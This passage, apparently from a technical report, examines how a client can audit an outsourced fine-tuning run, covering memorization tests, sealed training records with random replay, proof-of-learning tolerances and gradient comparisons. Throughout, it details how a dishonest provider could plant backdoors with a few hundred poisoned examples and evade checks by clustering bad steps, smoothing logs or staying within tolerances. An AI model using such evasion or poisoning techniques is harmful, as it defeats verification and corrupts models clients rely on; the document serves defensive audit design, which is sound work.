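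If 3% of the claimed examples are below the line, the provider skipped at most about 30% of them. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate, computed from a 1% sample, consistently separated honest segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data. The estimate is only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that data is missing. The auditor would retrain that segment to find out.

The test also exposed faked checkpoints. A provider might join the first half of one run to the second half of another, but the later checkpoints would show no memorization of the earlier data. It could also fill in missing checkpoints by averaging two real ones. The averaged checkpoints looked normal on a chart of validation loss but lacked the jumps that real training produces. With a 1% sample from each segment, the tests required about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

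The method's main weakness is that it can miss added data. The auditor can't measure memorization of texts it doesn't know about, and adding 50% more text to a segment left the memorization results looking normal. Large additions do make the weights move further than usual during the segment, as did a 5% addition of code to a run on web text. But the auditor has to know how far the weights should have moved, which may require retraining some segments. Neither test detects a modest addition confined to a few segments, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot spot inserted backdoors. When Su and colleagues built a memorization check of this kind and let an attacker work around it, 86% of the targeted changes to Qwen3-4B succeeded, the same rate as with no check.

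The insurer would have a more basic problem, because the method needs the order of the data and at least two checkpoints per epoch, and the insurer has only one per epoch. Every letter appears between each pair of its checkpoints, so no letter should stand out in any particular segment. The insurer can still compare its letters with held-out ones at each checkpoint, and would expect the gap to widen. But it couldn't tell whether a given gap reflects four epochs or two and a half without an honest run for comparison.

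### Recovering the training order from a finished model

The final weights contain a faint trace of the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this trace, developed to help a developer prove that someone else's model derives from its own. The auditor takes a known training order, measures the likelihood of each example under the finished model, and calculates the correlation between likelihood and position in the order. Examples from late in training should have slightly higher likelihoods. If the order was random and the model is independent of it, the expected correlation is zero and the auditor can calculate the false positive rate exactly.

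The correlations were small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but became clear over enough examples. The test covered more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families. For all but six, the chance of seeing a correlation at least as strong would have been at most about one in 100 million if the model were unrelated to the training order. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model documented as trained on a dataset without duplicates instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

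The insurer specified the order of its letters, so it could use this test too. If the letters were reshuffled for every epoch, it could check each of the four orders separately. A provider that stopped after 60,000 steps never reached the fourth epoch, so the model should show no correlation with that epoch's order. With all 800,000 letters, a correlation of 0.01 would be about nine standard errors from zero, but a correlation of 0.001 would be less than one standard error from zero and could not be distinguished from chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested orders from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and it is unclear how strong the signal would be after a much shorter fine-tuning run. Finding no correlation would therefore be a reason to suspect cheating but would not prove it.

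A correlation also does not show that the provider completed every step. If the provider skipped every second batch, the letters in the remaining batches would still be in the right order. The test also needs an order to check, because it cannot reconstruct an unknown one.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, get somewhat closer to reading the training order directly. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on six datasets in sequence, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier distinguished facts in the first dataset from facts in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for facts it had not been trained on. But it first needs examples whose training stage is already known, and it did no better than chance when the six datasets were mixed from the start. Since the insurer ordered shuffled letters, it should expect to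 find no such distinction. A clear division into early and late letters would suggest that the provider had trained on them in blocks instead.

### Limits on any test of the weights

Even a client who could interpret the weights perfectly could not answer every question about the model. Thudi and colleagues showed in their work on forging that different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights cannot prove that the provider kept a particular document out of the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, backdoors exist that no practical test can detect.

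Poisoned training does not automatically produce these backdoors. Khilar notes that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and cites an argument that backdoors learned from poisoned examples are easier to recover. The proofs Khilar lists also concern image models and simpler networks, not large language models. This is reassuring for someone who worries only about poisoned letters, but less so for the insurer, whose provider had full control of the weights and could have edited them by hand after the last step.

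## Sealed training records and random spot checks

If the insurer plans the audit before training starts, it can check the run itself instead of looking for traces in the finished model. The provider keeps a record of every step and commits to it. The auditor later picks some steps at random and recomputes them. Berghoff outlined such a scheme in 2020, and in November 2026 Xia and colleagues published a detailed version for fine-tuning, called ReplayAudit. Spot checks take far less computation than repeating the whole run, and they reliably catch a provider who cheats often, but they usually miss one who needs only a few bad steps.

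### The order of events

A spot check means little unless things happen in the right order. In ReplayAudit the order is as follows:

1. **Fix the specification.** The client and the provider agree on the starting model and the settings, and hash them into a short fingerprint. The client commits to its dataset with a Merkle root. They also agree how many steps the auditor will check and how it will choose them.
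2. **Train and commit.** At every step the provider writes a small record and hashes it with a salt. Every few steps it also saves a full checkpoint.
3. **Seal.** After the last step the provider publishes a hash that covers all the records, together with the hash of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges it.
4. **Draw the challenges.** Only now does the auditor obtain a random number, which determines the steps it will check.
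5. **Open.** For each chosen step, the provider hands over the last checkpoint before it, and the batches and records from there to the chosen step.
6. **Replay.** The auditor loads the checkpoint, recomputes the steps and compares the results with the records.

If the auditor named the steps it would check before training, the provider could run those honestly and cheat on the rest. If it named them after training but before the record was sealed, the provider could recompute those steps properly and write the results into the record.

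Suppose the provider saves a checkpoint every five steps and the auditor randomly picks step 35. The last earlier checkpoint was saved after step 30, so the auditor recomputes steps 31 to 35. On average, checking a step requires replaying three steps. Xia and colleagues require a match to the last bit. This is possible because their auditor uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, with settings that fix the order of additions. A provider that can't produce a file fails the audit. If the auditor's machine breaks down, the result is inconclusive.

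### False entries in a sealed record

Each record in ReplayAudit contains:

- the step number and the fingerprint of the specification;
- a hash of the training state before the step and another of the state after it;
- the batch's position in the data order, with a proof that the batch belongs to the client's dataset;
- a hash of the previous record's commitment;
- the loss, the size of the parameter update and the learning rate, as the provider reports them.

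Excluding the reported figures, a record takes about 200 bytes, so the insurer's 100,000 records would take about 20 megabytes. In tests on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, hashing and committing added less than 1% to the time of a step, but the settings that make replay exact slow training much more.

Each record is linked to the previous one, so if the provider altered record 40,000 after sealing, its commitment and every later one would change, and the last would no longer match the seal. The provider could still seal a record that was false when written.

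Xia and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51, then sealed the record with all three in it. The auditor drew ten steps at random: 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74. The first seven passed. At step 35 the recorded update size was zero, but the replay produced about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run without checking the remaining steps. Step 19 was not in the sample, and step 51 was never reached, but separate checks aimed at those two steps exposed both faults. An honest step passed its check. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

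A replay also can't check what happened before the checkpoint it starts from, so a single false step in the record can hide a very large change to the model. Suppose the provider swaps in a completely different set of weights between steps 60,000 and 60,001 and then trains correctly to the end. Every later step is computed correctly, but from the wrong weights, and only one of the 100,000 transitions is false. Berghoff describes a related trick, in which the provider reports an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but runs many more, on a large amount of poisoned data. Nobody can confirm the number without replaying that stretch.

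### Missing links

A record also has to tie together everything that matters, because a provider can exploit whatever it leaves out. Xia and colleagues removed parts of the record one at a time, on a tiny test model, and looked for cheating that then got through:

| Part left out | False record that passes |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the specification | The provider trained from a different base model |
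| Hash of the batch | The provider used data outside the committed dataset |
| Hash of the checkpoint | The provider forged the checkpoint in the last block of steps |

The auditor's software can also have gaps. An earlier version of theirs did not require replaying the whole stretch from the checkpoint to the chosen step, and it accepted two forged records that the current version rejects.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report another gap in their design for checking training runs in scientific work. The design divides a run into segments, each with a starting checkpoint and final weights, but does not require the segments to connect. A researcher could therefore commit genuine segments from one run and submit the model from another. The fix is to check that each segment ends with the weights the next one starts from, and that the last segment ends with the submitted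 model. Su and colleagues build this into their system by storing one state at each boundary, as both the end of one interval and the start of the next.

The insurer could check all 100,000 of these joins without a GPU. Both hashes at a join should come from the same saved state on the provider's machine, so they should be identical, with no rounding differences. The insurer would need heavy computation only to check what happened between joins.

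### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose a run has *N* steps, of which *k* are bad, and the auditor checks *s* different steps chosen at random. Write C(*n*, *r*) for the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The auditor has C(*N*, *s*) possible samples, all equally likely. It misses every bad step only if the whole sample comes from the *N* − *k* good ones, and there are C(*N* − *k*, *s*) samples like that. So

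Pr(at least one bad step in the sample) = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

For a run of 200 steps with ten checks, Xia and colleagues calculate a chance of 5.00% with one bad step, 22.83% with five and 40.85% with ten. In a long run the formula is very close to 1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)ᵏ, which is easier to work with. For the insurer's 100,000 steps it gives:

| Bad steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
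|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that replaying a bad step always exposes it, and they count only the steps the auditor draws. An auditor who replays from a checkpoint also covers the steps leading up to each drawn one, which can raise the chance of replaying a bad step. For 200-step runs with five skipped updates, checkpoints every five steps and ten random checks, Xia and colleagues calculate that chance as 55%, compared with a 22.83% chance of drawing a bad step. A provider who knows this can remove most of the advantage by placing its bad steps just before checkpoints.

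Large-scale cheating is easy to catch. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 checks would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that fabricated 10% of a run. This holds however long the run is. To have the same chance of finding one bad step among 100,000, the auditor would have to check 95,000.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the formula on small models with up to about 500,000 parameters. Their forger trained honestly for part of the run, then committed its last real checkpoint again for every step it skipped. The verifier checked ten segments. When the forger had skipped 10% of the run, the formula predicted that at most 35% of forgeries would pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. The 49% was mostly bad luck, because 22 of 45 forgeries passed and in 21 of those the verifier had not drawn a fabricated segment. In the other case, it drew a segment with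 35 real steps and 15 fake ones, but its tolerance was too loose to reject it. When the forger had skipped half the run, no forgery passed.

### How far apart to put the checkpoints

Frequent checkpoints reduce the compute needed for replay but take up space. In the 7-billion-parameter test, which trained a LoRA add-on, a full checkpoint took about 61 megabytes. At that size, the insurer's provider would need 1.2 terabytes to save one every five steps. If the insurer had ordered full fine-tuning of its 8-billion-parameter model, each checkpoint would hold 24 billion numbers. At two bytes each, the 20,000 checkpoints would fill nearly a petabyte.

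With checkpoints every five steps, checking 1,000 of the insurer's steps would mean replaying about 3,000, or 3% of the run. Xia and colleagues' verifier would replay closer to 4,000, because it also confirms the loss just before each chosen step. When the chosen step is the first after a checkpoint, this means replaying the previous five steps too.

Su and colleagues put checkpoints much further apart and check whole intervals. They estimated the computation and storage needed for a run of a million steps in which a committee of five rechecks 5% of the intervals. With a checkpoint at every step, the audited run would need 16.5 times as much computation as an unaudited one, largely because the committee would have to load and authenticate so many files. With 2,000 steps per interval, it would need 1.14 times as much, and storage would fall by a factor of nearly 2,000.

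But long intervals help a provider that can cluster its cheating. If the insurer's run had 100 intervals of 1,000 steps, checking one interval at random would cover 1% of the steps. If the provider scattered 250 bad steps at random, they would fall in about 92 of the intervals, so the auditor would have about a 92% chance of picking an interval that contained at least one. If the provider put all 250 in a single interval, the chance would be 1%. When an auditor checks whole intervals, *N* and *k* in the formula have to count intervals, not steps.

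Another way to save space is to check during training. Nguyen and colleagues have the researcher commit to the checkpoints at the end of each epoch, learn which segments the verifier has drawn, and delete the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Checking during training creates a loophole if the total number of checks is fixed, because once the verifier has used them all, the researcher can fake the rest of the run without risk of being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that the researcher learns nothing about later checks from earlier ones.

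### Backdoors that need only a few steps

Spot checks will catch a provider who skips training steps to save money, because it has to skip many of them. It is harder to say how many bad steps a provider needs to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents required hardly depends on the size of the model or the dataset. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

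Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn to switch to German after a trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The attack therefore works as well in a longer run, but a fixed number of checks is less likely to catch it. To keep the same chance of catching 250 bad steps, the auditor has to check the same share of the run, so the number of checks grows with the run's length.

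If the insurer's provider put one poisoned letter in each of 250 batches, checking 1% of the steps would catch it about 92% of the time. The provider could instead pack all 250 letters into eight batches of 32, which would reduce the chance of detection to 8%. Souly and colleagues have partly answered the question of whether the backdoor would still work.

The researchers took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at three points in its original training and gave it batches of only poisoned text. The backdoor worked strongly after four batches at all three points. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so the model saw about 4,000 poisoned examples, many more than 250. In related tests, batches with a higher share of poisoned text also required more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however much each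 one contains. Later clean training weakened the backdoor, but it still worked some of the time after five poisoned batches followed by about a thousand clean ones.

Another of their experiments is closer to the insurer's case. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in batches of 32, with all the poisoned examples at the end. With a constant learning rate, 100 poisoned examples were enough for an effective backdoor. They mixed these with 100 clean examples, so all 200 would fill about seven batches. An audit of 1% of the steps would have a 7% chance of catching at least one of those seven.

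The attack was much less successful when the learning rate fell towards zero by the end of the run, as it does in many real runs. Poison at the beginning also mostly failed, because later clean training removed the backdoor. These results should only partly reassure the insurer, because Souly and colleagues studied attackers who can change only the data. A provider could also raise the learning rate for those seven steps, or pass off a hundred secret updates as one.

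### Checking every batch

The insurer can check the recorded data for every step, not just a sample. It has the letters and specified their order, so it can work out which 32 letters belong in each batch, hash them and compare the result with the provider's record. An ordinary computer can do this for all 100,000 steps. The check would find any record of a wrong batch, even if the cause was an honest mistake, such as a data loader that started from the wrong place after a crash.

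A dishonest provider can pass a check of batch hashes. It also has the training data, so it can record the hash of the correct batch and train on a different one. Checking every hash forces the provider to falsify the record, but the false entry looks like any other until somebody replays that step. If the auditor replays a random 1% of the steps, a single poisoned batch has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. Batch hashes also don't show whether the provider changed the learning rate or added an extra term to the gradients.

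Jin and colleagues' system divides each training step into blocks of computation, and they recommend verifying the input block at every step to guard against poisoning. This check is stronger than comparing hashes because it tests whether the computation started from the agreed data. It would still miss a provider who leaves the data alone but tampers with the weights later in the computation.

A batch hash fixes which examples the provider claims to have used, but an auditor who does not hold the dataset can't tell from it whether those examples came from the client. To show that they did, the provider has to supply a Merkle proof for the batch against the root that the client published. Xia and colleagues include these proofs in their protocol, but their prototype checks only the hashes and positions of the batches. The auditor also needs to check positions, because a provider that only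 had to prove membership could train on the same few letters over and over.

### Using the training log to choose steps

Random sampling makes no use of the figures that the provider reports for each step. A step with four times the agreed learning rate tends to change the parameters more than its neighbours do, so it might make sense to look there first. Xia and colleagues give every step a score based on *d*, the change in loss since the previous step, and *u*, the size of the parameter update:

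score = |*d* − median of *d*| / spread of *d* + |*u* − median of *u*| / spread of *u*

The spread is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median, a measure that a few extreme values barely affect. The 15% of steps with the highest scores form a priority group. The auditor takes about 80% of its checks from this group and the rest at random from the remaining steps. Only a replay can show cheating, so a high score is not evidence of it.

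Suppose 5 of 100 steps used the wrong learning rate and two of them are among the 15 in the priority group. With 12 checks, the auditor draws 10 from the group and 2 from the other 90 steps. The chance of missing all five bad steps is

C(13, 10) / C(15, 10) × C(85, 2) / C(90, 2) ≈ 0.095 × 0.891 ≈ 0.085

so it has a 91.5% chance of drawing at least one. Without the scores it would need 37 checks to get above 90%.

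Xia and colleagues measured how much time this saves on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. For each kind of cheating, they worked out how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of drawing a bad step, then timed an audit of that size on an honest run:

| Deviation | Bad steps in priority group | Checks, random → guided | Median audit time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at four times the learning rate | 2 | 37 → 12 | 265 s → 135 s | −49% |
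| 10 steps at four times the learning rate | 5 | 20 → 6 | 189 s → 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 | 37 → 46 | 265 s → 365 s | +38% |

These savings depend on information a real auditor lacks, because the researchers used the known positions of the bad steps to set the number of checks. An auditor who doesn't know how many bad steps there are, or how many of them have high scores, can't tell whether 12 checks are enough or 46 are too few.

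Skipped updates were hard to find in larger models as well. In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the priority group contained 9 of 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. A skipped update is unusual because its size is zero, but enough ordinary steps scored even higher to keep most skipped updates out of the group.

The provider also writes the log, so it can falsify the figures in it. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the bad steps with smooth, ordinary-looking values, none of those steps reached the priority group. The auditor then needed 92 checks out of 200 for a 90% chance of drawing a bad step, compared with 74 for plain random sampling. Replaying a smoothed step would expose the false figures, but the auditor can no longer use the scores to find it. Berghoff noted in 2020 that a provider could similarly evade auditors who favour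 intervals in which the weights change a lot, by falsifying the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out.

Nguyen and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about logs in general. None of the statistical detectors they tried could tell a fabricated run from an honest one when the forger copied its figures from real training. A cautious auditor would therefore first choose a random sample large enough to be useful on its own, then add checks guided by the log. The random checks would then be just as effective even if the log was misleading and the extra checks were wasted.

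### Deposits and fines

An audit that often misses cheating can still deter it if failing costs enough. The provider pays a deposit before training starts and loses it, along with the fee, if the audit fails. Su and colleagues derive their minimum fine, which here is the deposit, by comparing what the provider can expect to earn from honest work and from cheating. As before, *p* is the chance of detection, *f* the rate of false rejections and *V* any outside gain from an undetected deviation. Let *R* be the fee, *C* the cost of honest training, *S* the amount saved by cheating and *L* the deposit. The expected earnings are

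honest: (1 − *f*)·*R* − *C* − *f*·*L*

cheating: (1 − *p*)·(*R* + *V*) − (*C* − *S*) − *p*·*L*

Honest work pays better when the first amount is larger than the second. The training cost *C* cancels out, which leaves

(*p* − *f*)·(*R* + *L*) > *S* + (1 − *p*)·*V*

and therefore

*L* > (*S* + (1 − *p*)·*V*) / (*p* − *f*) − *R*

Suppose the fee is $1,000, cheating saves the provider $400 and has a 5% chance of being detected, and honest work has a 0.5% chance of being rejected. With no outside gain, the deposit has to exceed 400/0.045 − 1,000, or about $7,900, to make cheating unprofitable. If somebody would also pay the provider $10,000 for an undetected backdoor, the deposit has to exceed 9,900/0.045 − 1,000, or $219,000.

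A deposit of that size would drive away honest providers too. With a 0.5% chance of losing both the fee and the deposit through an audit error, an honest provider would lose $1,100 on average, more than the entire fee. The client would have to pay much more for the job or find an audit with far fewer such errors.

The required deposit falls quickly as the chance of detection rises. In the million-step run that Su and colleagues modelled, with 2,000 steps per interval, checking 1% of the intervals required a deposit of about $2,436, while checking 10% required about $256. The extra computation rose from 3% to 28% of the amount used in unaudited training. In the simpler model of Xia and colleagues, the minimum fine falls from 19 times the gain at a 5% chance of detection to 3.38 times at 22.83% and 1.45 times at 40.85%.

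The chance of detection therefore depends on why the provider is cheating. If honest training costs $800, a provider has to skip about half the steps to save $400. Even an audit of 1% of the insurer's 100,000 steps would almost certainly catch that, and with *p* close to 1 the formula gives a negative deposit, which means that losing the fee is punishment enough. A 5% chance of detection is more typical of a provider who tampers with one step when the auditor checks 5% of them. That provider saves almost nothing on computing, so it must have another reason to cheat.

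Deposits work least well against a provider acting for a competitor or a foreign government. Su and colleagues assume that everyone involved is trying to maximise expected earnings, but such a provider may not care about earnings, and its sponsor may be happy to cover the loss. The provider's outside gain *V* may not be an amount of money, in which case the formula cannot be applied. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection also permanently destroys trust in a provider. That should worry a company that depends on repeat business, but not one set up for a single attack.

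Only the chance of detection protects the insurer against a provider like that. The auditor would have to check about 35% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching a backdoor confined to seven steps.

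## Comparing a replay with the record when arithmetic is inexact

The chances of detection given for a spot check hold only if replaying a bad step always exposes it. It does if the auditor can require a match to the last bit, as Xia and colleagues do. But an auditor whose GPU differs from the provider's gets slightly different weights even when the provider is honest, so it has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference it will attribute to rounding. A provider who knows the tolerance can try to keep its changes within it. If replay exposed only half of the bad steps it reached, checking 1% of the insurer's steps would catch a provider with 250 bad steps about 71% of the time instead of 92%. If every bad step stayed within the tolerance, replaying all 100,000 steps would expose none of them.

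Changes small enough to pass the auditor's check can also add up. Suppose the auditor divides the insurer's run into 2,000 stretches of 50 steps. When the provider is honest, the replayed weights differ from the recorded ones by up to 0.002, and the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.003. A provider that pushes the weights by 0.001 in the same direction in each stretch will pass every time. If later training neither cancels nor amplifies the pushes, they add up to 2, which is 1,000 times the largest honest difference. Random errors of 0.001 per stretch would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.045. The auditor never measures the total, because each replay starts from the provider's recorded weights, which already contain the earlier pushes.

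### Proof-of-learning

Much of the work on replay with a tolerance builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 mainly to settle disputes about who trained a model. The trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The auditor then:

1. checks that the starting weights look like a random draw from the stated distribution, or come with a proof-of-learning of their own;
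2. measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and ranks these moves within each epoch;
3. replays the largest few moves in each epoch;
4. compares each result with the next recorded checkpoint.

A replayed stretch passes if

d(W_replayed, W_recorded) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. Jia and colleagues tried several distances, including the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) and the largest difference in any single weight.

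They chose the largest steps because honest training steps tend to be small, while a thief who joins a stolen model to the record of an unrelated run leaves one huge step. In their experiments, replaying the largest step of every epoch would have found it, whereas replaying the same number of steps at random would have found it one time in 390. They acknowledged that a forger who knew how many steps the auditor would replay could prepare for this, and suggested adding some random checks.

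The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay but well below the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between independent models. When they replayed the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, it was 95.5%. Using deterministic operations reduced this to 57%, but made training much more expensive and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Deterministic operations didn't help with ResNet-50, a larger model.

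Auditors replay short stretches, each from a recorded checkpoint, so that rounding errors have little time to grow. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a checkpoint about once per epoch, or every 390 steps, was enough to keep the error well below that of a full rerun.

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a record takes at least as much work as training the model. Their evidence was mostly experimental. The forgeries they tried either failed the check or saved no work. They also conjectured that working backwards from the final weights always takes at least as much work as training, but they did not know how to prove it.

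Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon produced false records that passed, using significantly less computation than honest training. Congyu Fang and the seven inventors of proof-of-learning then attacked the method themselves. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), they found that the earlier attack worked only with loose settings, which an auditor could tighten. Their own false records took even less computation and passed even when the auditor replayed every update, because the tolerance was too loose.

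The insurer is in a better position than the judge of an ownership dispute. Its specification fixes the starting model, the data, their order and the settings before training, which leaves a forger fewer choices. But the auditor can't determine from the specification how large the tolerance should be.

### Why nobody can calculate the right tolerance

An ideal tolerance would be just large enough to allow for rounding. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, one exists. If the auditor wants to accept at least a share τ of honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves this, δ_min. If it is willing to accept at most a share λ of false steps, there is a largest tolerance that respects this limit, δ_max:

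Pr(difference ≤ δ, if the step is honest) ≥ τ requires δ ≥ δ_min

Pr(difference ≤ δ, if the step is false) ≤ λ requires δ ≤ δ_max

The tolerance must be at least δ_min to accept honest records and at most δ_max to reject forged ones, so no tolerance can do both if δ_max is smaller than δ_min. An auditor also can't work out δ_max without assuming something about how forgers behave.

The proof gives no method for finding either number. Rounding noise depends on the chip, the software, the current weights and the stage of training, and nobody has a precise model of it. Jia and colleagues had assumed that the noise follows the same distribution at every step, which would justify a single fixed tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that a fixed tolerance can be loose enough in some settings to let forgeries through. They therefore tried a tolerance that scales with the size of the update:

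‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded update, g′ is the replayed one, and α is a constant. The rule limits the difference in direction as well as in size. With α = 1 it stopped every attack known at the time, but it still lets the two updates point almost 60 degrees apart. It suits an auditor looking for records that bear little relation to real training, but a provider that trains properly and then slightly alters the updates would easily stay within the limit.

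Choi and colleagues similarly divide the replay error by how far the weights moved during that stretch of training, averaged over the recorded and replayed versions. An error of 0.01 is small if the weights moved by 1 and large if they moved by 0.02.

Neither adjustment comes with a proof of robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove such a check robust, and that progress would require a better understanding of how training behaves. Choi and colleagues accept this and test their protocol against a range of attacks instead. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making proof-of-learning robust to adversaries as future work.

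### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues also lack a proof, but their OVIG system compares replay and record in much more detail. The auditor replays an interval and gets weights that differ slightly from the recorded ones. It then uses the same batch to compute the gradient at both sets of weights and compares the two gradients.

Gradients show how much a difference in the weights matters for training. Suppose that shifting one weight by 0.001 changes its gradient by 0.1, while shifting another by the same amount changes its gradient by only 0.00001. A distance between weights treats these shifts as equal, but the gradients differ by a factor of 10,000. More generally, for a small difference Δ between the two sets of weights,

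g(W + Δ) − g(W) ≈ H · Δ

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The drawback is that this comparison misses a shift that hardly affects the gradient on the chosen batch, even if it changes how the model responds to other inputs.

Su and colleagues also avoid reducing the comparison to one number. If two gradients have a million entries each, the Euclidean distance between them is 1 whether every entry differs by 0.001 or one entry differs by 1 and the rest match exactly. Percentiles distinguish these cases. The median difference is 0.001 in the first case and zero in the second, while the largest is 0.001 in the first and 1 in the second.

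**Calibration.** Before the provider starts, the client or somebody it trusts sets the limits:

1. Train honestly for a few intervals, for example five, and save the state at each end.
2. Replay every interval on several types of GPU and record how much each gradient entry differs from the original.
3. For each entry, keep the largest difference found on any GPU in any interval. Do this once for the absolute difference and once for the difference relative to the size of the gradient.
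4. Sort each set of differences and note 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th.
5. Multiply them all by three as a safety margin.

Su and colleagues used ten GPU models, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. During the audit, the auditor calculates the same percentiles for the interval it has replayed. With P for the audited interval and B for the calibrated profile before the safety margin, the interval passes only if

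P_abs(p) ≤ 3 · B_abs(p) and P_rel(p) ≤ 3 · B_rel(p)

for all 23 percentiles *p*. A single excess among the 46 comparisons is enough to reject it.

For large models, the auditor can use a random sample of gradient entries, drawn after the provider has committed to the record. In a test on one layer of Qwen3-4B, sampling 200,000 of 24.9 million entries cut the time to compute the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds per step and barely changed the limits. But the sample covers only 0.8% of the entries, so it will usually miss a large difference that affects just a handful.

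Without the safety margin, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. Su and colleagues then applied the wider limits to training jobs other than those used for calibration. Changing the GPU that did the replay caused no false rejections in nine combinations, and changing the maximum input length or the layers that LoRA trained caused at most one in 1,000. Changing the dataset caused more. Limits calibrated on a set of mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals on a set of general instructions, though the reverse test produced no rejections. At the higher rate, an auditor who checked 25 intervals would reject an honest run about 24% of the time, so the insurer should calibrate on its own letters.

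Su and colleagues tested the audit against four departures from the specification: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. In each test, they tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The audit rejected every altered interval and no honest ones, at interval lengths from one step to 4,000. Even in the closest case, where the provider changed a single token of Qwen's input, the differences at one-step intervals averaged about 700 times the limit.

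**Targeted manipulation.** The harder test used an attacker who knew the gradient limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as it could without exceeding them. To favour the attacker, Su and colleagues picked the 100 cases out of 10,000 that the model got right by the narrowest margin. With no audit, the attack changed the answers in 86% of these cases for Qwen3-4B and in all of them for ResNet-152 and BERT-large, a smaller language model. It changed none when the limits were enforced.

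They ran the same attack against a check in the style of proof-of-learning, which accepted any replay within a fixed Euclidean distance of the recorded weights. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Steps per interval | Weight distance: Qwen3-4B | Weight distance: BERT-large | Weight distance: ResNet-152 | Gradient limits: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
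| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

Honest replays drift further apart as intervals get longer, so the weight check needs a larger tolerance, and the attacker can use all of it. Even at one step per interval, where both checks stopped the attack on Qwen, the weight check allowed a push about 100 times as strong as the other check did.

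This is good evidence for comparing gradients, but it doesn't show that every comparison of weights would fail. The weight check used a fixed limit and ignored how far the weights had moved, unlike the versions from Fang and colleagues and from Choi and colleagues. The attacker was also limited to choosing how hard to push, since the chosen wrong answer determined the direction. An attacker who shaped its push to fit the percentile limits might do better.

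The gradient limits have a similar problem to a fixed tolerance. Su and colleagues calibrate them on early training, when differences between an honest provider's record and the replay are usually largest, and use the same limits until the end. This helps avoid false rejections, but later in the run it lets a provider deviate by more than rounding would explain.

Su and colleagues' million-step example requires 14.3% extra computation when 5% of the intervals are rechecked and each interval has 2,000 steps. That figure excludes calibration and comes from training one layer of Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent. The system also requires at least three of the five committee members to be honest. It offers no privacy during an audit, which would be a problem for an insurer whose letters describe its customers' claims.

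The insurer's provider would use AdamW. Su and colleagues' protocol checks AdamW's running averages separately, but they treat attacks on the optimizer's state as out of scope. Comparing gradients at the end of an interval cannot reveal a false running average, because the gradient depends only on the weights and the batch. The false average would affect later training, and a replay of the next interval would start from it.

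### Gradient statistics without a replay

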